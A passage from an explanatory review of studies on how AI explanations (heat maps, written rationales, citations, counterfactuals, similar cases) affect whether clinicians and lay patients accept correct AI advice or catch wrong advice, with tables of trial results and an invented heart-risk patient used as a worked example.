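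The choice of chart can affect how useful an explanation seems. In an online survey, 206 clinicians compared three displays of feature attributions (SHAP scores) for a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will need a breathing tube. The displays showed how the scores changed over time, using a force plot (in which arrows show what raises or lowers the prediction), a bar chart or a colour-coded grid. The clinicians found the grid the most useful and the closest to how they work. A study that used only the force plot could therefore have underrated attributions because of how they were drawn.

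## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong recommendations

A clinician who validates recommendations well accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Researchers can measure this with two rates:

- Acceptance of right advice = right recommendations followed / all right recommendations
- Rejection of wrong advice = wrong recommendations overruled / all wrong recommendations

Doctors' overall accuracy can rise even when one of these rates falls. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, doctors accept 75% of the right answers and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so they are correct about 60 + 12 = 72 patients. With explanations, they accept 90% and reject 40%, so they are correct about 72 + 8 = 80, but they miss 12 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 8. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change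 in behaviour would lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 65%.

Some researchers measure reliance only in cases where the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's, because a clinician who already agreed did not have to rely on it. Their rates cannot be compared with rates from studies that also count cases where the two agreed at first.

### Experiments before 2025

Some early experiments gave clinicians only correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians read X-rays with advice that either marked the abnormality on the image or did not. The marks made internal medicine and emergency physicians more accurate but had no significant effect on radiologists. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment could not test whether the marks help physicians reject wrong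 advice.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 radiologists, internal medicine physicians and emergency physicians simulated AI advice about chest X-rays, some of it wrong. One group saw local explanations, which marked the part of the X-ray the advice was based on. The other saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with prototype images from other patients.

| | Local (marked region) | Global (prototypes) |
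|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations, which marked regions of the image, helped physicians accept correct advice. But when the AI was wrong, physicians got only about a quarter of the diagnoses right with either type of explanation. Prinster and colleagues also measured trust by how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice. Physicians trusted local explanations more, whether or not the advice was correct, but did not rate them as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the difference in their trust. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment did not test whether either type is better than none.

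In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from deliberately biased models. The 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. One of the biased models favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the table shows how much each kind of support changed that figure.

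| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, and that difference was not statistically significant. These clinicians saw only one image at a time, unlike the researchers who exposed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 models.

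*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer overall benefit. In one experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, using an AI score either alone or with a heat map. In a parallel experiment, 48 factory workers looked for faults in circuit boards.

| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, heat map |
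|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Right advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The factory workers got better at both accepting right advice and overruling wrong advice, while the radiologists improved only at accepting right advice. Radiologists with and without heat maps found the same share of the X-rays with lesions, 90.4%, so the heat maps helped only by reducing false alarms on healthy lungs. Radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer of the AI's errors, but this is weak evidence of harm because the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays.

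The difference between the two jobs may come from how easily people can check a highlighted spot. A worker can look at a circuit board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring right advice

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reported on a randomised crossover trial from *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

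Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI, which would take a reader who is right 70% of the time to about 81%. This improvement combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations. An earlier version of the study, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, compared annotated predictions with plain ones. Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. The paper does not report a similar reduction in over-reliance.

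One study concludes that rejecting right advice did more damage than following wrong advice. That result depends partly on the AI's accuracy. The AI made 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, so each reader had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. The result could differ at a hospital whose AI is less accurate, or where a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

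*Calibrating Reliance* describes the same tendency in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals and six kinds of task, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and heart recordings. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow the AI can therefore still improve the average result. But it does not help clinicians catch the AI's errors, which is the reason for keeping them in the process.

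### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

Written rationales might do better, because they contain statements that a clinician can check against the patient. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and a CT or MRI image, typing in a diagnosis rather than choosing from a list.

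One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possibilities with a short justification for each), or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| | Single diagnosis | Differential | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
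| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points (not significant) | +2.5 points (not significant) | +12.2 points |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Right diagnosis followed, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis followed, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
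| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The rationale group was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being able to check the reasoning and override flawed suggestions. Their figures support that explanation only when the rationale is compared with the differential, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a rationale as with a single diagnosis.

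Part of the rationale group's advantage came from more accurate AI answers, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. The rationale's effect was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed the cases where support could make the most difference.

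In the row for right diagnoses with wrong explanations, radiologists followed 94.0% of the diagnoses. They may have recognised the right diagnosis for themselves and sensibly ignored the explanation. But if they had been using the explanation to test the diagnosis, its faults should have made at least some of them hesitate.

The rationales in the trial set out image features, clinical clues and reasons for excluding other diagnoses, according to LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen*. A radiologist can check a statement such as "the mass has a calcified rim" against the scan, and can use medical knowledge to judge whether such a rim suggests the proposed disease. But nothing on the screen shows whether GPT-4 based its diagnosis on the rim, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that such explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

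A sound argument may be enough for deciding about one patient. If the rim is there and points to the disease, the radiologist has a reason for the diagnosis regardless of how the model reached it. A rationale poses a harder problem when its statements are all true but it omits the finding that contradicts its conclusion.

The result for the differential is surprising, since doctors use differentials to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and these were not always the same cases across formats. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but the experiment cannot show whether doctors would find the remaining mistakes easier or harder to spot.

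### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Citations give the reader something outside the model to check. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering a question, then links its answer to the sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the system's answer and judged whether each cited source supported it, whether or not they thought the answer was right. They could then change their own answer.

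The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The next table covers the cases in which the physician's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
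| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were very good at rejecting wrong advice when they saw no support for it, but they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support for a wrong one.

In the disagreements shown in the table, the AI was right 84% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 67% of the time when none did. The physicians changed their answers in 75% of the supported cases but only 25% of the unsupported ones, so they treated the sources as a much stronger signal than they were. As a result, they also rejected the AI's advice in 33 of the 50 cases where it was right but its sources looked weak.

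The experiment does not prove that the citations caused these changes. It did not randomly assign "supportive" and "unsupportive" sources, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. No comparison group saw the same answers without citations.

An answer can be wrong even when the source it cites is accurate and relevant. Suppose a nurse enters the invented patient's blood pressure as 150 when the reading was 130. The model returns a risk of 25% instead of 18%, and the software cites a guideline that recommends preventive treatment at a risk of 20% or more. A doctor who opens the guideline will find that recommendation, but reading it won't reveal that the blood pressure was entered incorrectly.

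### Noticing an error without changing the decision

Clinicians can find a fault in an explanation without changing their decision. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), ten British radiologists staged lung cancers by grading the main tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread to other organs. The AI was a mock-up based on a consultant's real reports, with one recommendation altered for each participant to create a disagreement, so the explanations were accurate by design.

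Each radiologist staged three patients, first alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and finally with one of three explanations:

- Heat maps exposed mistakes about individual lesions, because the radiologist could look at the highlighted place on the scan.
- Decision trees exposed mistakes in classification, because they showed the steps between the lesions and the stage.
- Plots of high-level features could also expose faulty logic, but most participants found them hard to interpret.

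All three explanations made the radiologists more willing to adopt the system, but only one radiologist changed a staging after seeing an explanation. The recommendation alone often showed which lesions the AI had counted, so the explanation may have come too late to add much. The radiologists may also have already staged most patients correctly. The study had ten participants and one patient per explanation, too few to show how often an explanation would prevent a mistake.

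In the interviews, participants often blamed the explanation for faults it had correctly revealed in the AI's logic, such as an oversimplified criterion based on a lesion's distance from the main tumour. Choosing explanations by their ratings is therefore risky, because a developer who replaced one that radiologists disliked could remove evidence of a fault in the AI.

Clinicians can also come to trust an AI because its reasons match their own, without checking its answer. In the earlier melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, trust rose slightly with the overlap between the signs the AI listed and those the clinician had chosen (correlation 0.09).

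### Designs that make people check

People may skip an explanation because checking it takes too long. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an argument from earlier research that over-reliance can be reasonable, because a rational user will not check a prediction when the effort of checking outweighs the risk of following a wrong one. For example, if an alert is wrong once in 20 times and each check takes two minutes, staff spend 40 minutes for every error they could find. Designers can make explanations faster to check, or show them only where an error is likely or would be serious.

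Another approach is to have clinicians give their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that in the dermatology experiment with physicians and lay people, seeing explanations before forming their own view made users rely more on the AI.

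The drawback of answering first is that people may defend their first answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they appeared before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The participants in *Calibrating Reliance* also answered first, and their main mistake was rejecting correct advice. But answering first does not always prevent people from learning from the AI. The physicians with the citation system also answered first, and they gained almost 12 points.

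Some researchers call designs that deliberately slow the user down "frictional". Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never Tell Me the Odds*, tested one with 16 orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. The doctors made a diagnosis and then, instead of an AI recommendation, saw similar cases with and without a fracture. They became more confident and found the cases helpful, especially if they had less experience, but their accuracy did not clearly improve.

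The bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is stronger evidence that contrast can expose mistakes, but its participants were not clinicians.

A display can also give arguments for and against each diagnosis. For the invented patient, the argument for treatment is a risk of 25%, based on an age of 60, smoking and a blood pressure of 150. The argument against is that a blood pressure of 135 would bring the risk below the threshold, and the record contains only one reading. Only ten clinicians tested the for-and-against display in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, so the evidence from clinicians is limited.

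Arguments against a diagnosis have to be specific enough to change the doctor's mind. In the radiologist trial, the differential offered five alternatives, yet doctors followed its wrong first choice more often than they followed a wrong diagnosis given alone. A list of alternatives doesn't show which finding would distinguish between them. A more useful display would read, "If a second reading is below 136, this patient does not qualify."

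Questions from the AI may be an easier way to get clinicians to check a recommendation. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's advice. Reflective questions made people more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, but asking people to think about their own confidence made no significant difference. Unlike "How sure are you?", a question such as "Was the patient in pain when the nurse took this reading?" would direct the doctor to a specific fact.

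### The system's record on similar patients

A display can also warn of errors without explaining the current prediction. In a controlled study, 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*). Showing the AI's accuracy on earlier cases similar to the current one improved their decisions, and it helped most when the AI was confident but wrong. Showing its overall accuracy, the figure developers most often report, did not improve their decisions.

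An AI's overall accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so a doctor cannot use it to decide which recommendations to doubt. Suppose an AI that reads scans is right 90% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on scans blurred by movement. The 90% figure would reassure a doctor looking at a blurred scan, while the 60% figure would be a reason to repeat the scan. The AI's own confidence score may not reveal the problem, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers about images unlike those it learned from.

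Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better, so a questionnaire about understanding would have missed the benefit.

*Engaging with AI*, however, found that a chart of the system's past performance probably led people to rely on the system more, even when it was wrong. The two results may differ because a general record encourages trust in every case, while a record for similar cases can be good or bad depending on the patient. The way each study presented the information could also matter.

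The software also needs enough similar cases with known outcomes. If the AI was right in 14 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. The figure also depends on how the software measures similarity, as does the choice of which patients to retrieve. One person's outcome can't show whether a ten-year risk prediction was right, so the display should compare predicted and actual rates in a group, with a statement such as "Of 200 similar patients with predictions near 25%, 34 had a heart attack or stroke." The doctor could see from the observed rate of 17% that the model overestimates the risk for this group.

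### What allows a reader to detect an error

No trial has compared independent evidence, contrast and checkable claims directly, but the experiments suggest that they serve different purposes. If somebody enters a blood pressure of 130 as 150, an attribution would correctly show that the 150 raised the predicted risk. A rationale could explain why high blood pressure damages arteries, and the similar cases would be patients who really had high blood pressure. All three explanations would look normal because they start from the wrong number.

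Measuring the pressure again would reveal the error, because the new reading does not depend on the model or the record. An attribution or a counterfactual can still help show which measurement is worth repeating.

A case or argument against the AI's recommendation gives the clinician a reason to look again, but does not show whether the recommendation is right. Without further evidence, it can make people doubt correct advice as well as wrong advice, as it did in the bird experiment.

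A checkable claim helps clinicians catch a wrong recommendation if the recommendation depends on that claim. For example, when an AI stages a cancer by counting lesions, the stage depends on claims like "There is a lesion here", which the radiologist can check on the scan. A recommendation to treat a patient does not depend in this way on the claim "Guidelines recommend treatment above 20%", because the claim would still be true if the patient's risk were 18%.

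A developer can test any explanation by planting an error in the input or the model and checking what changes on the screen. If the explanation looks just as convincing as before and does not direct the clinician to anything outside the model, it cannot help them catch that error.

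## Explaining a result to patients

Patients have fewer ways than clinicians to check a recommendation, so an explanation mainly has to help them understand the result and decide what to do. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, recommends explaining in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and how it may affect the patient's options. Patients may also ask why the result applies to them in particular.

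The 25% is easiest to explain as a count of people. The model predicts that, of 100 people with the same age, blood pressure and smoking habit, 25 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years and 75 will not.

A patient who asks "How sure is it?" could be asking about two kinds of uncertainty. Even a perfect model could not predict whether this patient will be among the 25 or the 75. The figure of 25 may also be wrong. If the patient's usual blood pressure is anywhere between 140 and 160, the model's estimate ranges from 21% to 29%. Another blood pressure reading would narrow that range, but the patient still would not know which group they will be in.

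Doctors explain results to patients in more ways than current software does. *Examining Physicians’ Explanatory Reasoning in Re-Diagnosis Scenarios for Improving AI Diagnostic Systems* found nine broad kinds of explanation in interviews with seven physicians, including logical arguments, examples, test results, analogies and emotional appeals. Which kind the physicians used depended on the patient and the stage of the diagnosis. Ploug and Holm, in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current ideas of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests, because patients are likely to seek kinds of explanation that the usual methods do not give.

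### The same result in four forms

The table puts the invented patient's result into words that a doctor or an app could use.

| Form | Wording for the patient | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "An average person of your age has a risk of 11 in 100. Yours is 25 in 100 because you smoke and because of your blood pressure." | Why is my risk high? |
| Counterfactual | "If you did not smoke, the model would put your risk at 14 in 100, below the level at which we offer treatment." | What could be different? |
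| Similar patients | "Of 50 past patients much like you, 13 had a heart attack or stroke within ten years and 37 did not." | What does this risk mean? |
| Points score | "You get one point for your age, one for smoking and one for your blood pressure. Three points mean a risk of 25 in 100." | How did you get this number? |

The choice of baseline for an attribution affects how much the patient may feel blamed. If a 60-year-old smoker with high blood pressure is compared with the average patient, age contributes most to the risk, and the patient is not at fault for that. If the comparison is with other 60-year-olds, only smoking and blood pressure remain, which the patient may take as criticism. Both comparisons are correct, so a doctor can keep the second and soften it by starting with "Everyone's risk rises with age." Doctors also need to be careful with the word "because", since an attribution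 does not by itself show a cause, as the editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* points out.

The counterfactual is the most useful of the four for a patient who wants to act, but also the most likely to overstate the benefit. The 14% is the model's figure for a non-smoker, not a forecast for this patient after quitting. "If you had never smoked" is closer to what the model learned but sounds like blame for something the patient can no longer change, while "If you stop smoking" is more helpful but makes the 14% sound like a promise. Two sentences avoid both problems: "The model gives 14 in 100 to a non-smoker of your age with your blood pressure. Stopping now would lower your risk too, but probably not that far at first." Mentioning the treatment level is also risky, since a patient may conclude that anyone who quits can refuse the tablets.

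The similar-patients statement places little blame on the patient and shows that most people in this position stay well. The phrase "much like you" can mislead, because the software matched three inputs, while the patient may be thinking of a parent who died young or of a daily swim. If the clinic gave many of those 50 people preventive treatment afterwards, 13 is too low an estimate for someone who declines it. A doctor should say how many were treated, and should not single out one patient who had a stroke.

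A patient can recalculate the points score on paper and spot a wrong entry. But with whole-number points, a fall in blood pressure from 150 to 149 could seem to cut the risk almost in half, which would give the patient more false hope than the counterfactual does. Some patients may also hear "a point for smoking" as a mark against them, so "smoking adds one point to the risk" is safer wording.

None of the four statements shows the patient how certain the result is, so a separate sentence has to describe the model's accuracy and the quality of the measurements.

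### Healthy people in the role of patients

Researchers at Michigan Technological University asked students to play patients with stomach and bowel symptoms. A simulated system called MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, which was the most likely condition but not the correct one. The recommended diet seemed to help at first, but then the symptoms got worse, and over six simulated weeks MediBot changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten.

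In the first experiment, 80 students received either no explanation, a general introduction to how MediBot worked, or a weekly chart of how likely each disease was, with a short text. The weekly explanations raised satisfaction, especially when the first diagnosis began to fail. The introduction warned students that MediBot starts with the most likely disease and can be wrong. It did not make them more satisfied when MediBot was wrong, but it did help them understand the method afterwards.

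The second experiment divided 113 students into four groups. Each week, one group read a written rationale, one saw the rationale with charts, one saw it with past cases, and one got no explanation. The groups differed clearly only in the weeks when the diagnosis was failing. In those weeks, students with charts or past cases were more satisfied than those with text alone or no explanation. Text alone was no better than no explanation, and charts and cases did about equally well.

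An app that explains a changed diagnosis when it changes could therefore keep patients from giving up on it, but that may not be good for them. A patient who lost confidence in the third week and went to a doctor might have got the right diagnosis sooner, and the richer explanations made students more satisfied while the system was still wrong. The students were also young and healthy, and they knew the diagnosis had no consequences for them.

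*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 750 healthy people. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot then gave either no explanation or one of three types: how the user's answers influenced the diagnosis (an attribution), a counterfactual, or "social proof", an appeal to other people.

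The kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust in the diagnosis of migraine (P = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (P = 0.09), though the second result was closer to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The disease mattered more, as the difference in trust between the two diseases was significant for the attribution, for social proof and for no explanation, and just missed significance for the counterfactual (P = 0.053).

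Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations do little when people already know the disease, and that the form of the explanation matters when they know less. The first conclusion fits the data, but the second rests on a P value of 0.09, so it is a reasonable idea to test in another experiment rather than a finding.

Their theoretical argument may be more useful to a designer. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else. Someone who expected a migraine wants to know why the chatbot chose temporal arteritis over migraine, and a list of influential symptoms may not explain that. The invented patient might be comparing themselves with a 60-year-old neighbour whom the clinic has offered nothing. If the neighbour has the same blood pressure but doesn't smoke, "you smoke" answers the question, even though age has the largest score when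 the comparison is with the average patient. A doctor can ask which comparison a patient has in mind, and an app could offer a choice.

Woodcock and colleagues also note that the company and the health service want users to trust and follow a symptom checker's advice, while users want to know what is causing their symptoms. An experiment that scores explanations by trust measures how well they meet the first goal.

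### Patients and counterfactuals

The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes a comparison of physicians with "patient proxies", people who stood in for patients in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were.

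One possible reason is that a counterfactual repeats what a physician already knows. In a study by Brown and colleagues, nurses and physicians rating explanations were unenthusiastic about a counterfactual that only replaced poor vital signs with healthy ones. A patient, however, may not know which measurement matters or how much it would have to change.

People also seem to prefer counterfactuals when they want to change something. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual explanations for automated buildings with causal ones, such as "The meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m." People strongly preferred the counterfactual when they felt a need for an explanation and wanted to change the situation. They preferred the causal explanation when they were short of time or not very interested. The study was not about medicine, but its findings could apply to patients.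 A patient deciding whether to stop smoking or take tablets might prefer a counterfactual, whereas a patient with an inherited disease may only want to know what caused it.

Satisfaction is a weak reason to choose counterfactuals for patients, though. In Tešić and Hahn's salary experiments, counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend changes that the AI's predictions did not justify. A patient could be satisfied with "If you did not smoke, your risk would be 14 in 100" because they mistake it for a forecast of their risk after quitting. To detect this misunderstanding, researchers would have to ask patients what they think will happen if they quit.

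### Sentences or charts

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) measured the effects of an explanation's content and format separately, in experiments with members of the public and medical students. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method that removes one input at a time and records how much the prediction changes.

Replacing the invented patient's smoking value with the average lowers the risk from 25% to 16%, so Occlusion-1 gives smoking 9 percentage points. A clinician can tell the patient, "With an average smoking value, the risk would be 9 points lower." SHAP's 6.4 points are much harder to explain because they are an average over six orders of adding the inputs. However, Occlusion-1's scores for age, smoking and blood pressure are about 11, 9 and 7 points, which add up to more than the 19 points that separate this patient's risk from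 the average patient's.

Participants reported understanding Occlusion-1 better than SHAP and trusting it more. But when the researchers took format into account, only the text version of Occlusion-1, not the chart version, did better than SHAP charts, so participants seem to have preferred the text. The comparison did not include a text version of SHAP, which might have done just as well. Comprehension was also self-reported.

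This seems to contradict the Michigan experiment, in which text alone did no better than no explanation, but the two studies used different kinds of text. One put attribution scores into words, and the other gave a narrative reason for a diagnosis that was going wrong.

Language models can now easily produce plain wording. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants compared medical notes with AI-written explanations of them. They preferred the explanation in 70% of responses and the original in 21%, and they answered 98% of factual questions correctly. The preference was strongest for an explanation of symptoms after COVID-19 written for an adult, and weakest for a migraine explanation written for a teenager and a mental health explanation written for a child.

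Here the model rewrote an existing note, so a doctor could compare the two versions. When a model writes a rationale for a prediction, the doctor has no original text to check it against.

### A rationale persuades lay people whether or not the AI is right

The largest experiment on this question is by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In it, 623 members of the public each judged 12 photographs of moles, half of them melanomas and half harmless, with light and dark skin shown equally often. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, close to its real accuracy. Everyone judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's help and once without.

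Participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form of support.

| | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

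The forms rank in the same order in every row, so those that led people to follow more of the AI's right answers also led them to follow more of its wrong ones. The loss was significantly larger with a rationale than with a prediction alone (P = 0.035), but the overall differences between the forms were not statistically significant.

The rationale has the best overall figure only because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gains and losses from a rationale would cancel out when the AI was right about 61% of the time. Averages also give equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm. Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, that leaves a gain of only about one point on those.

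Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people did 12 points better with a poor rationale than with a poor heat map, and 9 points better than with poor similar images. They apparently did not notice that the rationale was poor. According to Zewe, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The rationales rarely described a sign absent from the photograph. More often, they applied a real criterion to an unclear case. For example, the AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma on the grounds that one half did not match the other. A dermatologist knows that many harmless moles are a little uneven, but someone without that knowledge sees the unevenness and counts it as confirmation. Xu and colleagues accept that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautiously worded rationales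 might do less harm.

These participants made the diagnosis themselves, choosing between two possible answers based on one photograph, with nobody to ask. When a doctor explains a result to a patient, the doctor may already have rejected the AI's mistake, so the experiment applies most directly to someone who checks a mole with an app at home. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), where Xu works, describes how a patient can then arrive convinced of a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor has to argue against it as well as find the right one.

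### How resilient the physicians were

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses, in order, for photographs of skin diseases. Without the AI, they put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases and somewhere among the three in 16.1%. With the AI, which was right in about 79% of cases, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

A prediction without an explanation helped the physicians most, and a prediction with a rationale helped least (25.8 against 17.7 points for the first diagnosis), but the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever form the explanation took. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors because they check its explanations against what they know.

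The accuracy figures can't establish whether wrong AI advice misleads physicians less than lay people. Physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases before the AI's help, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, while lay people started near 70%. Accuracy also misses most of the ways a physician could be misled, because almost nine in ten first diagnoses were already wrong. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first writes "psoriasis", and the AI wrongly suggests eczema. If the physician switches to eczema, the score stays the same because both diagnoses are wrong. The melanoma task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer had been right before, and the switch lowered the score.

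Because physicians could give three answers, they could add the AI's suggestion in second or third place without giving up their own first choice. Many seem to have done so, since accuracy across all three answers rose twice as much as accuracy on the first. This caution was sensible, but it meant that they often didn't put the AI's correct diagnosis first.

Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13 points). This definition is flawed because it would also include someone who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the two or three cases it got wrong. The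 flaw partly accounts for the finding that deferential people had been less accurate on their own (65.8% against 72.5% among the public).

Other experiments give less reason to call physicians resilient. Half of the 33 physicians surveyed in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) trusted false AI diagnoses. The 220 physicians in Prinster's study got only about a quarter of the diagnoses right when the AI's advice was wrong. Physicians probably do resist errors better than the public on questions they know well, but skin disease, with an 11.5% baseline, is a poor test of this.

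Rationales did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with a rationale (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

### Who looks first

Half of the participants in each group saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Once everyone had seen the same information, the order made no significant difference to accuracy. The share of deferential people was higher when the AI's answer came first. Among the public, the average difference was 8.4 percentage points, though this was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those shown written rationales. The 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so this increase amounts to roughly four people.

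The evidence for letting people answer first is therefore weaker than the advice based on it suggests. Still, a doctor can easily follow that advice in a consultation by asking, "What do you think is raising your risk?" before showing the result. The answer also shows what the patient already knows. In the symptom checker experiment, prior knowledge mattered more than the form of explanation.

Xu and colleagues also suggest showing the public similar images instead of a rationale, since comparing pictures takes more active effort. Their own figures only partly support this, because when the AI was wrong, similar images did less harm than a rationale but more than a heat map or a prediction alone. They also propose stating the AI's uncertainty for each case and presenting its answer as preliminary information for a professional to confirm. In the Columbia article, Xu describes a system that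 would help patients come to the doctor with their observations, the remaining uncertainties and questions, instead of a verdict.

### Telling patients how the doctor used the AI

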